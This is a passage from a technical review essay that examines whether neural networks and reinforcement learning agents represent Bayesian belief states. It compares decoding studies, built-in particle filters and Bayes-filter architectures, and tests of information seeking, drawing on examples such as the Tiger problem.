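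The researchers also built a three-dimensional level with two parallel hallways. The agent started in one of them at random and could tell which one it was in only near the exit. Until the agent could see out, the decoder assigned probability to both hallways. As soon as it could, the probability shifted to the correct one. All three training methods gave this result.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the memory encodes the agent's uncertainty as well as its position, but the hallway test supports a weaker claim. Before the agent reaches the exit, even an ideal observer's memory would contain no information about which hallway the agent is in, and a decoder reading such a memory can learn the even split from its training labels. The test shows that the memory did not encode the wrong hallway and that it incorporated the deciding observation once the agent made it. It doesn't show that the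 memory could represent unequal odds, such as 0.6 and 0.4.

They scored the decoder against the agent's true position and did not compute a reference posterior. Computing one with the Bayes filter would have been easy for the small room, because it has a limited number of positions and the experimenter knows the effect of every move. Comparing the decoder's output with this posterior would have shown, for example, whether the three states remaining at step 32 had the right probabilities.

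The need for a reference is clearest in another of their levels, a 9-by-10-unit room that looked almost the same from opposite sides. Only faint pulses of light moving along the walls broke the symmetry. Here the decoder also received the agent's starting position and heading, yet its output often peaked at two symmetric positions. An ideal observer could have used the lights to tell the two apart, so either the memory had lost this information or the decoder had failed to extract it. A multimodal output can therefore be a sign of a poor memory.

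Different kinds of error can produce the same average loss. In this room, the best-known version of their method, which predicted up to 30 steps ahead and used the agent's actions, had an average loss of 0.69. A decoder that always split its probability equally between the true position and one other would also have a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, but so could one that was usually confident and right but occasionally confident and wrong.

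### Where the decoder supplied the answer

Guo and colleagues also decoded the positions of objects, and some of their results bear on the sceptics' objection. In a room where the objects never moved, the decoder located them accurately from every network's memory. The researchers think the decoder had memorised the positions from its training labels. In an outdoor level with a fixed set of maps, they think the memory encoded which map the agent was in, and the decoder supplied the object positions for that map.

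When objects appeared in new places each episode, the decoders recovered almost nothing about them. The researchers suspected that the networks did not encode the objects because they had little effect on later images. To test this, they built one room where touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point and another where the objects did nothing. For the network that used the agent's actions, the decoder's loss was 0.086 with the objects that sent the agent back and 0.164 with the inert ones. Information about the inert objects disappeared as soon as the agent turned away.

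In the room where the objects mattered, the decoder's output also reflected negative evidence. After the agent had seen one of the two objects, the decoder remained unsure where the other was but gave less probability to places where the agent had looked and found nothing, as a Bayes filter should. But a flexible decoder could do the same with a memory that only recorded where the agent had looked, so the result does not show whether the memory or the decoder ruled those places out.

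### Maps and generative models

*Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* uses "belief state" for any vector that is enough to predict future observations, which is broader than a posterior over hidden states. Its main analysis used a simulated city where coloured buildings stood in new positions each episode. A handwritten program moved the viewpoint, so training there did not involve reward. The researchers compared the decoded positions and maps with the true ones, not with a reference posterior.

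Networks trained to predict further ahead kept more of this information, up to a point. The researchers argue that recent images are often enough to predict the next one, so a network can often predict a single step without remembering the city. The contrastive networks gave the best position decoding but poor maps. Networks with a generative model, which can produce several possible images instead of one average, gave the best maps. Map error was about 117 for a generative model that predicted 12 steps ahead and used a memory that compresses new information into what it already holds, compared with about 160 for a contrastive model that predicted one step ahead.

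The map decoder used squared error, which it minimises separately for each pixel. If a building stands on one of two sites, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the best map therefore shows a faint building on each site, at 60% and 40% of full strength, rather than one building at the impossible midpoint. On a plain background, the faintness can be read as a probability. But the map does not show that there is only one building, because it treats the sites separately. We also cannot tell from the error averaged over the whole map whether a faint building reflects justified doubt or a failure to remember.

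The generative model could be a better test than either decoder because it learns from the agent's images and actions, without labels for the hidden state. If a researcher generated many futures from the memory of an agent in one of two identical corridors, and 60% of them showed the exit of one corridor, those odds could not have come from position labels. The published sequences show that the model retained information about buildings after they had left the field of view, which tests memory more than odds. The researchers warn that expressive generative models can learn to ignore the memory, in which case their samples would only reflect how common each kind of image was in training.

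One of the memories the researchers tested stored a vector from every past time step. It kept everything the network put into it, yet maps decoded from it were worse than those decoded from the memory that compressed its contents. The researchers suspect that their decoder could not extract the information. This leads them to ask what a belief state is, since a store of all past data contains all the information any model can have. They suggest looking for something more compact and easier to read. That would rule out a plain record, but whether a memory counts as a belief state would then be a matter of degree and would depend on how convenient it is to read.

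### Agents that receive their own position

Some of the best-known evidence for maps in memory comes from agents that never have to work out where they are. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train LSTM agents to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents had no vision, but at every step they received the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading relative to the start. The unobserved state was the layout of the house, which they could infer only by moving and checking whether a step forward took them the usual distance.

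These agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had not encountered before. A linear decoder was 98% accurate at detecting from their memory whether the last action had caused a collision. Another decoder mapped the free floor near the agent's path. Its maps overlapped the true ones by 32.5% on average (the area common to both divided by the area covered by either), against 12.5% for an untrained network. This is good evidence that training improved the memory's record of the layout.

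However, the decoder contributed part of the map. When an agent had travelled close to one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as one would expect in a corridor, though the agent might never have touched that second wall. Wijmans and colleagues write that predicting unseen places requires the decoder to know how houses are usually built, and that the agent's memory is "necessary but not sufficient". The decoder had learned about houses from its own training maps, so a plausible prediction about an unvisited place need not be encoded in the agent's memory.

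They also decoded the agent's earlier positions in the episode. The decoder was less confident about detours that had led back to roughly the same place. An ideal observer would have had no uncertainty about these positions, because the agent's history contained every one of them exactly. The decoder's lower confidence shows that the agent had forgotten the detour. This is evidence for selective memory, as the control view predicts, and not for a belief that represents uncertainty.

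In a further test, Wijmans and colleagues gave one agent's final memory to a second agent, which then made the same journey. Path efficiency rose from 62.9% for the original agents to 85.0% for the second agents, while memories from untrained networks helped no more than blank ones. The memory therefore contained useful information about the layout. But the second agent had learned to interpret such memories during its own training, much as a decoder does, and an agent can take a shorter route without assigning a probability to each possible layout.

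*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced the Memory Maze benchmark, in which an agent sees a randomly generated maze from a first-person view. The agent has to keep track of its own location, but the benchmark's decoders receive its true position and heading as extra inputs and predict the walls and the objects, so they do not test whether the agent knows where it is. The researchers supplied the position because the wall map uses global coordinates, which an agent cannot know from its own view.

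Recurrent networks were trained on a prediction task using recordings from a scripted explorer. In the small maze, a decoder applied to the best network's memory correctly classified 94.0% of the tiles as wall or floor. A decoder with only the current view scored 84.1%, and a constant answer that used neither scored 80.8%. In the large maze, the same kind of network reached 80.5%, barely more than the 78.7% from the current view alone. A decoder applied to an untrained network in the small maze did only marginally better than the constant answer, so the decoder could not have produced the higher score by itself.

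These scores measure how much of the maze a network remembers. The object decoder outputs coordinates and uses squared error, so an object that could be in either of two rooms would be placed somewhere between them. The benchmark also excludes the first 500 of the 1,000 steps in each recording, because until then the network may not have seen the whole maze. This makes sense for a memory test, which a perfect memory should pass with no errors. But it removes the period when an ideal observer would have been unsure, which is when a belief would have differed most from a best guess.

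### Localisation compared with a particle filter

In *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses*, Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016) had a reference for the correct belief state. They simulated a rat moving in the dark inside a familiar ten-sided arena, starting each trial at an unknown position. The rat received noisy estimates of its speed and direction and, whenever it touched a wall, of its distance and angle to that wall. Many places along the boundary could give the same reading.

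The researchers trained an LSTM network with 256 units to estimate the rat's position, using the true coordinates as targets and squared error as the loss, so the network was not an agent choosing actions for reward. They compared it with a particle filter that used 1,000 samples and knew the exact shape of the arena. The filter's posteriors were often stretched along an arc and often had several peaks. The network's position error fell sharply over about the first five wall contacts and then matched the filter's.

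Kanitscheider and Fiete also tested a method that kept only one estimate of the position and corrected it at each contact. It did much worse than the network, and its error grew over the trial. This comparison is more informative about the network's memory than the network's output is, because a network trained on squared error reports at most the mean of the posterior, even when that mean lies between two peaks. To report the right mean after the next contact, though, the network has to remember more than the current mean. In the two-corridor example, an observation that excludes the corridor at 10 metres should move the estimate from 4 metres to 0. If the agent had instead been certain that it was in a third corridor at 4 metres, the same observation should leave the estimate unchanged, so a memory that contained only "4 metres" could not produce the right estimate in both cases.

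To look for the uncertainty directly, the researchers fitted a linear regression from the network's memory to the covariances of the particle filter's posterior, three numbers that describe how widely the posterior spreads in each direction and how the two directions are related. The regression predicted all three on new trials, so the memory contained information about uncertainty as well as position. But covariances can't show whether the posterior has one peak or several. In the corridor example, two narrow peaks and one broad hump can both have a mean of 4 metres and a variance of 24 square metres. The spread also tends to shrink as a trial goes on, so some of the regression's success could come from information in the memory about elapsed time or the number of contacts.

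The case for multimodal information in this network therefore rests mainly on its accuracy. But a detailed record of past contacts could in principle support the same accuracy without an explicit posterior. The network's activity varied in only about 5.5 dimensions, so it probably did not store each contact separately. It could still have stored them in a mixed form, like the binary memory in the Tiger example.

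A second network had to work out which of 100 familiar arenas the rat was in, and where in that arena it was. The network itself was trained to output a probability for each arena, so a separate decoder could not have supplied these probabilities. Early in a trial it gave weight to several arenas, then to fewer as the rat touched more walls. The particle filter was a less reliable reference here. Even with 10,000 samples, it sometimes settled too early on the wrong arena because none of its remaining samples represented the right one. The network decided more slowly and was more accurate, so a disagreement with this filter would not have been evidence against the network.

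### Two identical landmarks

In *Spatial reasoning via recurrent neural dynamics in mouse retrosplenial cortex*, Voigts, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which the correct belief has exactly two peaks for part of each trial. A mouse in a dark circular arena had to find the more counterclockwise of two identical spots of light, each visible only from nearby. The researchers rotated the pair between trials but kept the distance between the spots the same.

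Suppose landmark B lies 90 degrees counterclockwise of landmark A. After the first sighting, the mouse could be at either one. If it then walks 30 degrees counterclockwise, it is either 30 degrees past A or 30 degrees past B. The mean of these positions is 75 degrees past A, where the mouse cannot be. The ambiguity ends once the mouse has walked 90 degrees. If a landmark appears there, it must be B. If none appears, the mouse must have started from B, so an ideal observer's belief collapses to one peak even without a second sighting.

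Voigts and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a one-dimensional version of the task. The network received noisy movements and the positions of landmarks, but not their identities. Each output unit had a preferred location, so the units together could represent several possible locations at once. After the first landmark, the output had two peaks, which moved with the agent and merged into one stable estimate after the second landmark. The two-peaked states did not develop when the researchers supplied the landmarks' identities. The network's position errors matched those of a nearly optimal particle filter, and a decoder could recover the filter's variance from the network's activity.

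This is more direct evidence of a multimodal belief than the covariance regression in Kanitscheider and Fiete, because the two peaks are visible in the network's output. The network also updated the peaks appropriately. The same landmark signal moved its activity to a different place depending on how far the agent had travelled since the first landmark, and a missing landmark changed the activity too. However, matching the filter's position error and variance doesn't establish that the network matched the filter's whole distribution, and in this task the two peaks start out equal. A stronger test would make one landmark more likely than the other and check whether the heights of the peaks matched those probabilities.

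In four mice, the researchers also recorded 50 to 90 neurons at a time in the retrosplenial cortex, a brain region involved in navigation. They decoded the mouse's position from this activity, along with whether it had seen zero, one or two landmarks. This could reflect only a count of landmarks, so they compared trials in which the mice had moved in nearly the same way around the second landmark but had reached it by different routes. The activity differed depending on whether the second landmark would turn out to be A or B, and activity in the five seconds before it appeared predicted whether the mouse would choose the correct port. The activity did not predict the choice in early training sessions in which the mice performed poorly.

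The mice therefore carried information from the first landmark that helped them interpret the second, but it need not have been a probability for each location. The direction and distance travelled since the first landmark are enough to identify the second, and a mouse could track these without representing two possible positions. Voigts and colleagues found that both the artificial network and the cortex represented position relative to the landmark between the two sightings, then shifted towards representing position in the arena after the second. An observer who knows how the landmarks are arranged can convert the direction and distance travelled into a two-peaked belief. The artificial network made this conversion in its output, whereas the mice only had to choose a port.

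## Built-in belief architectures compared with ordinary recurrent memory

In most of the experiments so far, the agent had a general-purpose memory and researchers looked for a belief inside it. A designer can instead build the belief in, by giving the agent a variable in the form of a probability distribution, a rule for updating it and a policy that reads it. But training usually adjusts the update rule to improve the agent's actions or predictions, so the variable can end up with the wrong probabilities, or with probabilities of something other than the hidden state.

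### A Bayes filter inside the network

Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2017), in *QMDP-Net*, designed a recurrent network for tasks such as steering a robot that has a map of a building but doesn't know where on the map it is. On a square grid, the network's memory is an array with one probability per cell. At each step, the network does four things:

1. It spreads the probabilities to the cells that the last action could have led to. A convolutional layer does this, applying the same learned weights around every cell, with a separate set of weights for each action.
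2. It reads the map to estimate how likely the latest observation would be in each cell, and multiplies each probability by this estimate.
3. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It calculates $Q(s,a)$, the value of action $a$ to a robot that knew it was in cell $s$, and averages these values over the belief: $q(a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$.

Steps 1 to 3 are the Bayes filter, with learned functions in place of the true probabilities. Step 4 is QMDP, a fast planning method that assumes the agent will know the state after its next action.

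The network learns by imitating an expert. Its loss depends only on how much probability it gives to the expert's actions, and the network never receives the robot's true position or the correct belief. Karkus and colleagues write that the aim is to learn "a good policy rather than a 'correct' model", because a wrong model can make up for the planner's approximations. They report that the network sometimes outperformed the QMDP algorithm itself, and attribute this to training the filter and planner together.

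The Tiger problem with 65% accurate hearing shows how a wrong model could help. QMDP assumes the tiger's location will be known after one more step, so it opens a door as soon as the probability of one side exceeds 0.90. With the true accuracy, this happens when the tiger has been heard on one side four more times than on the other, where the posterior is 0.92, but the optimal rule waits for a lead of five. A network trained to imitate an expert who follows the optimal rule could learn an accuracy of 62% instead. Its belief would be 0.88 at a lead of four and 0.92 at a lead of five, where the exact posterior is 0.96, and it would copy the expert perfectly. Alternatively, the network could learn the correct accuracy and a larger penalty for meeting the tiger. Its belief would then be exact and its actions would be the same, so training on the expert's choices would not favor either solution.

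A built-in filter therefore largely meets the consistency condition, since it follows Bayes' rule under the network's own model, but this doesn't guarantee that the model is true. The map connects the array to the world to some extent, because the network estimates the observations for each cell from the obstacles on the map, so the entries probably correspond to places. But the designers choose the grid by hand, and it may be coarser than the robot's real range of positions.

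### Weighted particles

An array with one entry per state is impractical when there are many states. A particle filter instead keeps a sample of possible states, called particles, each with a weight. When the agent acts, the filter moves each particle to a next state sampled from the transition model. It then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation in that state. It may also draw a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so that unlikely ones disappear. In the example of the two identical corridors, a filter with 1,000 particles could represent the belief by placing about 600 at 0 metres and 400 at 10 metres.

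If the transition and observation models are correct, the particles approximate the true posterior, and the approximation improves with more particles. In *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, Tan and Xu (2026) found that the error from particle filtering in a version of the Tiger problem fell from 0.144 with 8 particles to 0.012 with 512.

Two systems learn the filter's models as well. In *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2018), by Igl and colleagues, the particles are latent vectors whose meaning comes from training. The system learns its model by variational inference, which fits a model with hidden variables to data when the exact posterior is too hard to compute. *Discriminative Particle Filter Reinforcement Learning for Complex Partial Observations* (2020), by Ma and colleagues, trains the filter together with the policy. The weights on latent vectors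 have the form of a posterior, but this form doesn't determine which vector means "left corridor" and which means "right corridor". To compare such a belief with the true posterior, a researcher would have to train a decoder from the particles to the hidden state, and the built-in belief was supposed to avoid this reliance on a decoder.

The policy introduces another difficulty. A neural network usually takes a fixed list of numbers as input, and particles are an unordered set, so something has to summarise them. The mean and covariance are the simplest summary, but they are the same for two narrow corridors as for one broad hump between them. Ma and colleagues' system adds features from the moment-generating function, which averages $e^{tx}$ over the particles for several values of $t$. For the two corridors, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a normal distribution with the same mean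 and variance, the logarithms of these averages are:

| $t$ | Two corridors | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.523 | 0.520 |
| −0.5 | −0.51 | 1.00 |

The two beliefs are hard to tell apart at the first value of $t$ but easy to tell apart at the second, so how much the policy can learn about the peaks depends on which values of $t$ the system uses.

In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) varied only the summary across eight tasks, keeping the particle filter, learning algorithm and policy network the same. One of the more reliable summaries uses the slope of the logarithm above, which equals the mean position after each particle's weight is multiplied by $e^{tx}$. In the corridor example, this mean is 0.04 metres for $t = -0.5$ and 9.9 metres for $t = 0.5$, each close to one of the two peaks.

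Their main conclusion is that a summary that allows accurate reconstruction of the belief is not necessarily a good input for control. Pretraining the summary to predict something relevant to the task often helped much more, but it did harm when the summary lost information about uncertainty that the agent needed to decide what to find out. An agent's filter can thus contain a good approximation of the posterior while the network that chooses its actions receives something less complete or less convenient.

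### A distribution over learned encodings

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL*, use the true state only during training, when a simulator can provide it. Their system, Believer, learns in three phases. In the first, an encoder learns to compress the true state into a short vector that helps predict rewards and later encodings. A penalty discourages the encoder from including anything the current observation already shows. In the second phase, a recurrent network reads the history, and a generator combines its output with random numbers to produce samples of the encoding. Training on true states pushes the distribution of these samples towards the posterior. In the third phase, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy that receives the current observation and a set of samples.

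The running example is a small grid world called Sphinx. One of three boxes contains a reward of 1, and opening any box ends the episode. The agent can ask a sphinx which box is correct. Asking gives a reward of −0.2, and the answer is visible for a single step. The correct belief assigns a probability of one third to each box before the agent asks, and 1 to the correct box afterwards.

Of the three designs, this one has the best claim to representing a posterior over the true hidden state, because the true states define what the samples should look like. That claim covers only the part of the state that the encoder keeps, and it applies to the samples, not to the memory. The recurrent network carries its own activations forward, and the generator draws new samples from those activations at each step, much as the bottleneck in Kuo and colleagues' predictive agent was recomputed from a recurrent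 layer.

Like a decoding experiment, Believer therefore combines a recurrent memory with a second model, the generator, that learns from the true states to turn this memory into probabilities. The sceptics' objection applies here too, because the generator may be computing the probabilities from a record of the history. But Believer's policy receives these probabilities, so the agent as a whole has them even if its recurrent memory alone does not.

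To inspect the beliefs, Wang and colleagues retrained the system with two-number encodings and plotted the samples. After a hint, the samples formed a single cluster for the correct box. Without a hint, they covered all three clusters. This is the right pattern, but a generator can learn an even split from how often each box contains the reward, as a decoder can with two equally likely hallways.

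A variant called Lying Sphinx would allow a harder test. Here the sphinx gives a random answer half the time. If a random answer is equally likely to name any box, the correct probabilities are:

| Answers so far | Probabilities of the three boxes |
|---|---|
| "box 1" | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 |
| "box 1", "box 1" | 0.89, 0.06, 0.06 |
| "box 1", "box 2" | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 |

Wang and colleagues take Believer's high return on this task as a sign that it infers the state well from noisy answers. Counting how often Believer's samples fell in each cluster would show whether its probabilities matched the answers.

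### Returns compared with those of recurrent agents

A built-in belief might still be worthwhile if it helps an agent earn more reward, but ordinary recurrent agents are strong competitors. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov make this claim in the title of their paper, *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*. "Model-free" means that the agent learns to act without learning a model of its environment.

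In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Believer did much better than a recurrent agent. Both learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with networks as similar as possible and equal batch sizes. In Sphinx, Believer learned to ask for the hint and use it, which earns 0.8, while the recurrent agent did no better than opening a box at random, which earns 0.33 on average. But when the researchers removed the penalty for asking, all the methods they compared learned a nearly optimal strategy, so storing the hint was evidently not the main obstacle. When there is a penalty, an agent that asks for the hint before it has learned to use it loses reward, so it tends to stop asking.

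Wang and colleagues think that training on true states was a key reason for Believer's success, because a hint immediately improves the prediction of the state. The recurrent agent had no such training signal, so the gap in return can't show that a memory built to represent beliefs is better. A more complete belief didn't help either. When the researchers had the system model the whole state as an image, it failed in Sphinx and learned more slowly in another task.

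Tan and Xu compared a particle-filter agent with recurrent agents on four simulated walking bodies, after removing either the positions or the velocities from the observations. The particle agent learns a model of the environment, tracks the hidden state with particles, and plans by simulating what would follow from each particle. The recurrent agents were versions of two standard algorithms, PPO (GRU-PPO) and SAC. With little training data, the particle agent was broadly competitive with recurrent SAC on two bodies, Hopper and Walker2d, and usually better than GRU-PPO early in training. On HalfCheetah, it did well without velocities but poorly without positions.

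The results on the fourth body, Ant, show how much such comparisons depend on tuning. The particle agent learned quickly, but its policy collapsed when training continued. Between 40,000 and 49,200 steps, its average return was −396 with positions hidden and −518 with velocities hidden. Tan and Xu then restored some standard training settings and reduced the policy's updates to one every ten steps, a change they describe as decisive. With the same belief design, the averages rose to 893 and 822, although each comes from only three training runs. They do not claim that their method would beat recurrent agents after long training.

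*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) provides a closer comparison. RWKV is a recurrent architecture that, like a transformer, can process a whole sequence in parallel during training. Xiao's design splits its memory into a location $\mu_t$ and an uncertainty $\Sigma_t$, and the policy reads both. The experiment used a simplified version of this design, not a full RWKV network.

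In each episode, the agent has to guess a hidden label of −1 or +1. At each step it sees the label plus random noise, and it can guess or pay 0.05 to wait. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1. The noise level, $\sigma$, stays the same within an episode but varies between 0.3 and 1.2 across episodes, and the agent doesn't observe it. The average returns over three training runs were:

| Test episodes | No memory | Recurrent summary | Location and uncertainty |
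|---|---|---|---|
| All noise levels used in training | 0.909 | 0.924 | 0.919 |
| Hard | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.862 |
| Very hard | 0.809 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Noise above the training range | 0.630 | 0.643 | 0.650 |

Xiao suggests that explicit uncertainty helps in the hardest conditions, but the two recurrent agents differ by at most 0.007, while the reported spreads for the agent with the uncertainty term range from 0.013 to 0.030. The agent without memory comes close to both, so the task hardly tests what a memory contains.

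Even if two agents reliably earned equal returns, that would not show that they represent the same thing. The Tiger agent whose counter stops at a lead of two earns as much as one with a perfect Bayes filter. The two agents that Kuo and colleagues compared also earned similar returns on most tasks, although their bottlenecks were organised differently.

### Which papers check the belief

Since return leaves the question open, researchers have to test the probabilities themselves. Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference*, did this most thoroughly, but they did not train an agent to act. The other papers put more weight on behaviour:

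| Work | Test of the belief | Test of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | plot of samples in Sphinx | return |
| Xiao | calibration of the final guess | return |
| Tan and Xu | particle error in Tiger, plot of particles for a hidden velocity | return |
| Arcieri and colleagues | comparison with exact beliefs, calibration curve | none |
| *Belief-State Engine* | squared error of the probabilities | return and success rate |

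Xiao's calibration test takes the policy's preferences for the two guesses when the agent commits, converts them into probabilities, and measures how far these are from the actual frequency of correct guesses. With noise above the training range, the average gap was 0.160 for the agent with the uncertainty term and 0.164 for the ordinary recurrent one, so both were poorly calibrated there. The test does not use the uncertainty term, $\Sigma_t$, so it leaves open what that term contains.

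$\Sigma_t$ may well contain something other than uncertainty about the label. In the experiment, $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ come from running statistics of the observations, and one natural choice is their spread. If $\sigma$ is known and the first $n$ observations average $\bar{x}$, the exact log-odds of the label +1 are $2n\bar{x}/\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 1$ and an average of 0.5, the probability of +1 is 0.88 after two observations and 0.9997 after eight, but the spread is about the same in both cases. A variable that stored the spread would be useful to the agent, but it would not measure how sure the agent should be about the label.

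Training on reward does not fix the scale of the values in the "uncertainty" slot. The network could double them and halve the weights that read them without changing its actions. Xiao tried training the slots towards the mean and spread of the correct posterior. With noise above the training range, this agent's calibration gap rose to 0.170 and its return fell to 0.634. Xiao also sketches a proof that a policy reading the two slots can be nearly optimal, but the proof assumes that some decoder can recover the posterior from them.

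Tan and Xu's plot comes closer to a calibration test. In a task where the agent observes an object's position but not its velocity, they plotted the particles' mean velocity and the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The particles followed the true velocity when the system was stable but not when it was unstable. One could test calibration by counting how often the true velocity falls inside that range, which should be 80% of the time. Return would be a poor substitute for this count, because with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, an agent can act optimally using only the mean of its belief, even if the spread is wrong.

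Arcieri and colleagues built a filter from two neural networks, one for prediction and one for correction, and trained it only on observations and actions. Because training used no true states, labels could not have calibrated the filter's probabilities, as they can with a decoder. In a bridge maintenance problem with five hidden conditions, the learned beliefs predicted the true condition nearly as well as exact beliefs did, measured by log-likelihood. This is good evidence that the learned beliefs were close to the exact ones, because any shortfall in log-likelihood equals the average divergence between the two.

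They also report how often each belief's most likely condition was correct. For the fourth condition, the exact belief was correct 7% of the time and the learned belief 0%. For the third, the learned belief did better, at 61% against 47%. An ideal observer can therefore score worse than an approximation on some states, so this kind of accuracy is a poor measure of how close a belief is to the posterior.

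In a problem based on Swiss railway data, the learned filter was clearly worse than the exact one, with a divergence from the true states of 1.28 compared with 0.89. In a third problem, with continuous states, the calibration curve was close to ideal, but there was no exact belief for comparison. Arcieri and colleagues point out that their training method doesn't fix what each learned state means. The first state could stand for the best condition of the bridge or for some other one, and the filter would fit the observations equally well. Their results show that a learned filter can be accurate, though the data came from random actions, not from an agent pursuing reward.

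*Belief-State Engine* avoids the problem of meaning by supplying the true model of the environment. A separate program runs the exact Bayes filter and gives a language model the posterior but not the history of actions and observations, so the variable is the correct belief by construction. The researchers tested the system on Tiger and on a simulated network attack with 64 possible states, because each of six machines may or may not be vulnerable.

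The abstract reports improvements in return and calibration on both tasks, but the results support this only for Tiger. In the network attack, the agent with the exact filter had a mean return of −2.80, compared with 7.87 for an agent that described its belief in words, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The squared error of the filter's probabilities was also higher, at 0.908 against 0.779. This score depends partly on how much each agent found out, because each chose its own actions and therefore saw different evidence. If the filter's model was right, the gap can't mean that the written beliefs made better use of the same evidence, because no other probabilities have a lower expected squared error than the exact posterior.

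On Tiger, the agent with the exact posterior chose the correct door in 38 of 40 episodes, compared with 32 for the agent with the written belief. The agent with the written belief always opened a door on its first turn without listening, relying on the single 85% accurate reading it started with. The agent with the exact posterior listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door. If it also started with a reading, it had about 2.45 readings in all, close to the optimal rule's average of 2.7.

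## Does seeking information show that an agent tracks its uncertainty?

The Tiger agent loses 1 point each time it listens, and listening never earns points directly. An agent that was already sure where the tiger was would lose those points for no benefit, so an agent that listens despite the penalty seems to register that it does not know. If so, researchers could find evidence of uncertainty in the agent's behaviour, without a decoder.

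Decision theory makes the argument exact. Let $V(b)$ be the expected reward for opening the better door under the belief $b$, and let $b_o$ be the belief after hearing the sound $o$. For an agent that will open a door straight afterwards, one more sound is worth

$$\mathbb{E}_o[V(b_o)] - V(b)$$

before subtracting its cost. At 50/50, $V$ is −45. After one sound from either side it is −6.5, so the first sound is worth 38.5. To an agent that already knew the answer, a sound would be worth nothing, because it could not change the agent's choice.

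The objection is that reward can also train an agent to seek information as a fixed habit. Every Tiger episode starts with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door, so listening first is always worthwhile, and training reinforces it like any other useful opening move. The agent can then listen first without tracking its uncertainty, because it only has to recognise the start of an episode.

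### When the agent stops listening

A habit and a belief can produce the same first step, but they differ in when the agent stops. The table compares several rules, ignoring the discount on later rewards:

| Rule | Average number of sounds | Chance of choosing the right door | Average return per tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen once and trust the sound | 1 | 85% | −7.5 |
| Listen twice and trust the last sound | 2 | 85% | −8.5 |
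| Listen five times and trust the majority | 5 | 97% | +2.1 |
| Listen until two sounds in a row agree | 2.4 | 95% | +2.3 |
| Listen until one side leads by two | 2.7 | 97% | +4.0 |

The agent that listens twice does worse than the one that listens once, because it incurs a second listening penalty without becoming more accurate. It ignores the first sound, but even if it remembered both, it would still be right 85% of the time overall.

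The formula gives the same result. After one "left", a second "left" has a probability of 0.745 and raises the value of the better door to +6.7. A "right" has a probability of 0.255 and lowers the value to −45. The average is still −6.5, so the second sound is worth hearing only if the agent can go on listening when it conflicts with the first. The test is therefore whether the agent keeps listening after conflicting sounds and stops after matching ones.

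An agent can pass even this test while remembering only the previous sound. If it listens until two sounds in a row agree, it also continues after a conflict. After "left, right, right" it opens the left-hand door. The agent that waits for a lead of two keeps listening, because "right" leads by only one and the probability that the tiger is behind the right-hand door is 0.85. A researcher therefore has to look at what the agent does after the third sound as well as the second.

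A positive return is weak evidence that an agent tracks its uncertainty, because a fixed habit of listening five times earns +2.1. It is also an unreliable guide to the right stopping point. Waiting for a lead of three would earn about +5.2 per tiger without discounting, and a lead of two is the better stopping point only because discounting reduces the value of later rewards.

### Varying the reliability of the sounds

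An agent that waits for a lead of two might only be counting to a fixed limit. A harder test varies how reliable the sounds are. Suppose the agent's hearing is 85% accurate in half the episodes and 65% accurate in the others, and a light shows which. When its hearing is 65% accurate, the agent should wait for a lead of five. If it still opens a door at a lead of two, it meets the tiger 22% of the time and scores about −18 on average, compared with about −10 if it waits for five.

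The agents could again be hard to tell apart by return. Without discounting, a counter that always waits for a lead of four averages +4.2 with good hearing and −9.8 with poor hearing. An agent that correctly waits for a lead of two with good hearing and five with poor hearing averages +4.0 and −10.0. The lead at which each agent stops listening would distinguish them.

An agent could pass this version by memorising a limit for each light. Without the light, it has to work out the reliability from how well the sounds agree, and no rule based on the lead alone gives the right confidence:

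| Sounds heard | Lead | Probability that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 left, 0 right | 2 | 0.89 |
| 3 left, 1 right | 2 | 0.86 |
| 4 left, 2 right | 2 | 0.83 |

Each conflict makes poor hearing more likely, so the same lead justifies less confidence.

The wait-or-guess task in Xiao has this structure, because the noise level is hidden and changes from episode to episode. When Xiao tested the trained agents at several fixed noise levels, the one with the explicit uncertainty term waited longer at higher levels. Xiao considers this consistent with waiting that responds to uncertainty.

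But an agent with no memory would show the same trend. Suppose it waits whenever its latest observation lies between −0.5 and +0.5 and otherwise guesses the nearer label. It waits on 5% of steps at a noise level of 0.3 and on 23% at 1.2, because noisier observations fall in that range more often. This explanation is plausible because the memoryless agent in the experiment earned nearly as much as the others.

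Comparing two histories with the same length, average and latest observation can test whether an agent's decision to wait depends on anything beyond those three features. After the observations 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, an ideal observer that knows the range of noise levels gives the label +1 a probability of 0.97. After −1.0, 1.8 and 0.4, it gives 0.91, because the scatter suggests a noisy episode. An agent that was more likely to wait after the second history would have to be using its memory of the scatter.

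### Learning to look and learning to use the answer

Agents trained on reward often fail to seek information. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, trace this to a circular dependence. Seeking information increases reward only if the agent already knows how to use it, but the agent can learn to use information only after finding it. Early in training, seeking information therefore brings little reward, and the agent tends to stop, as with the paid hints in the Sphinx task.

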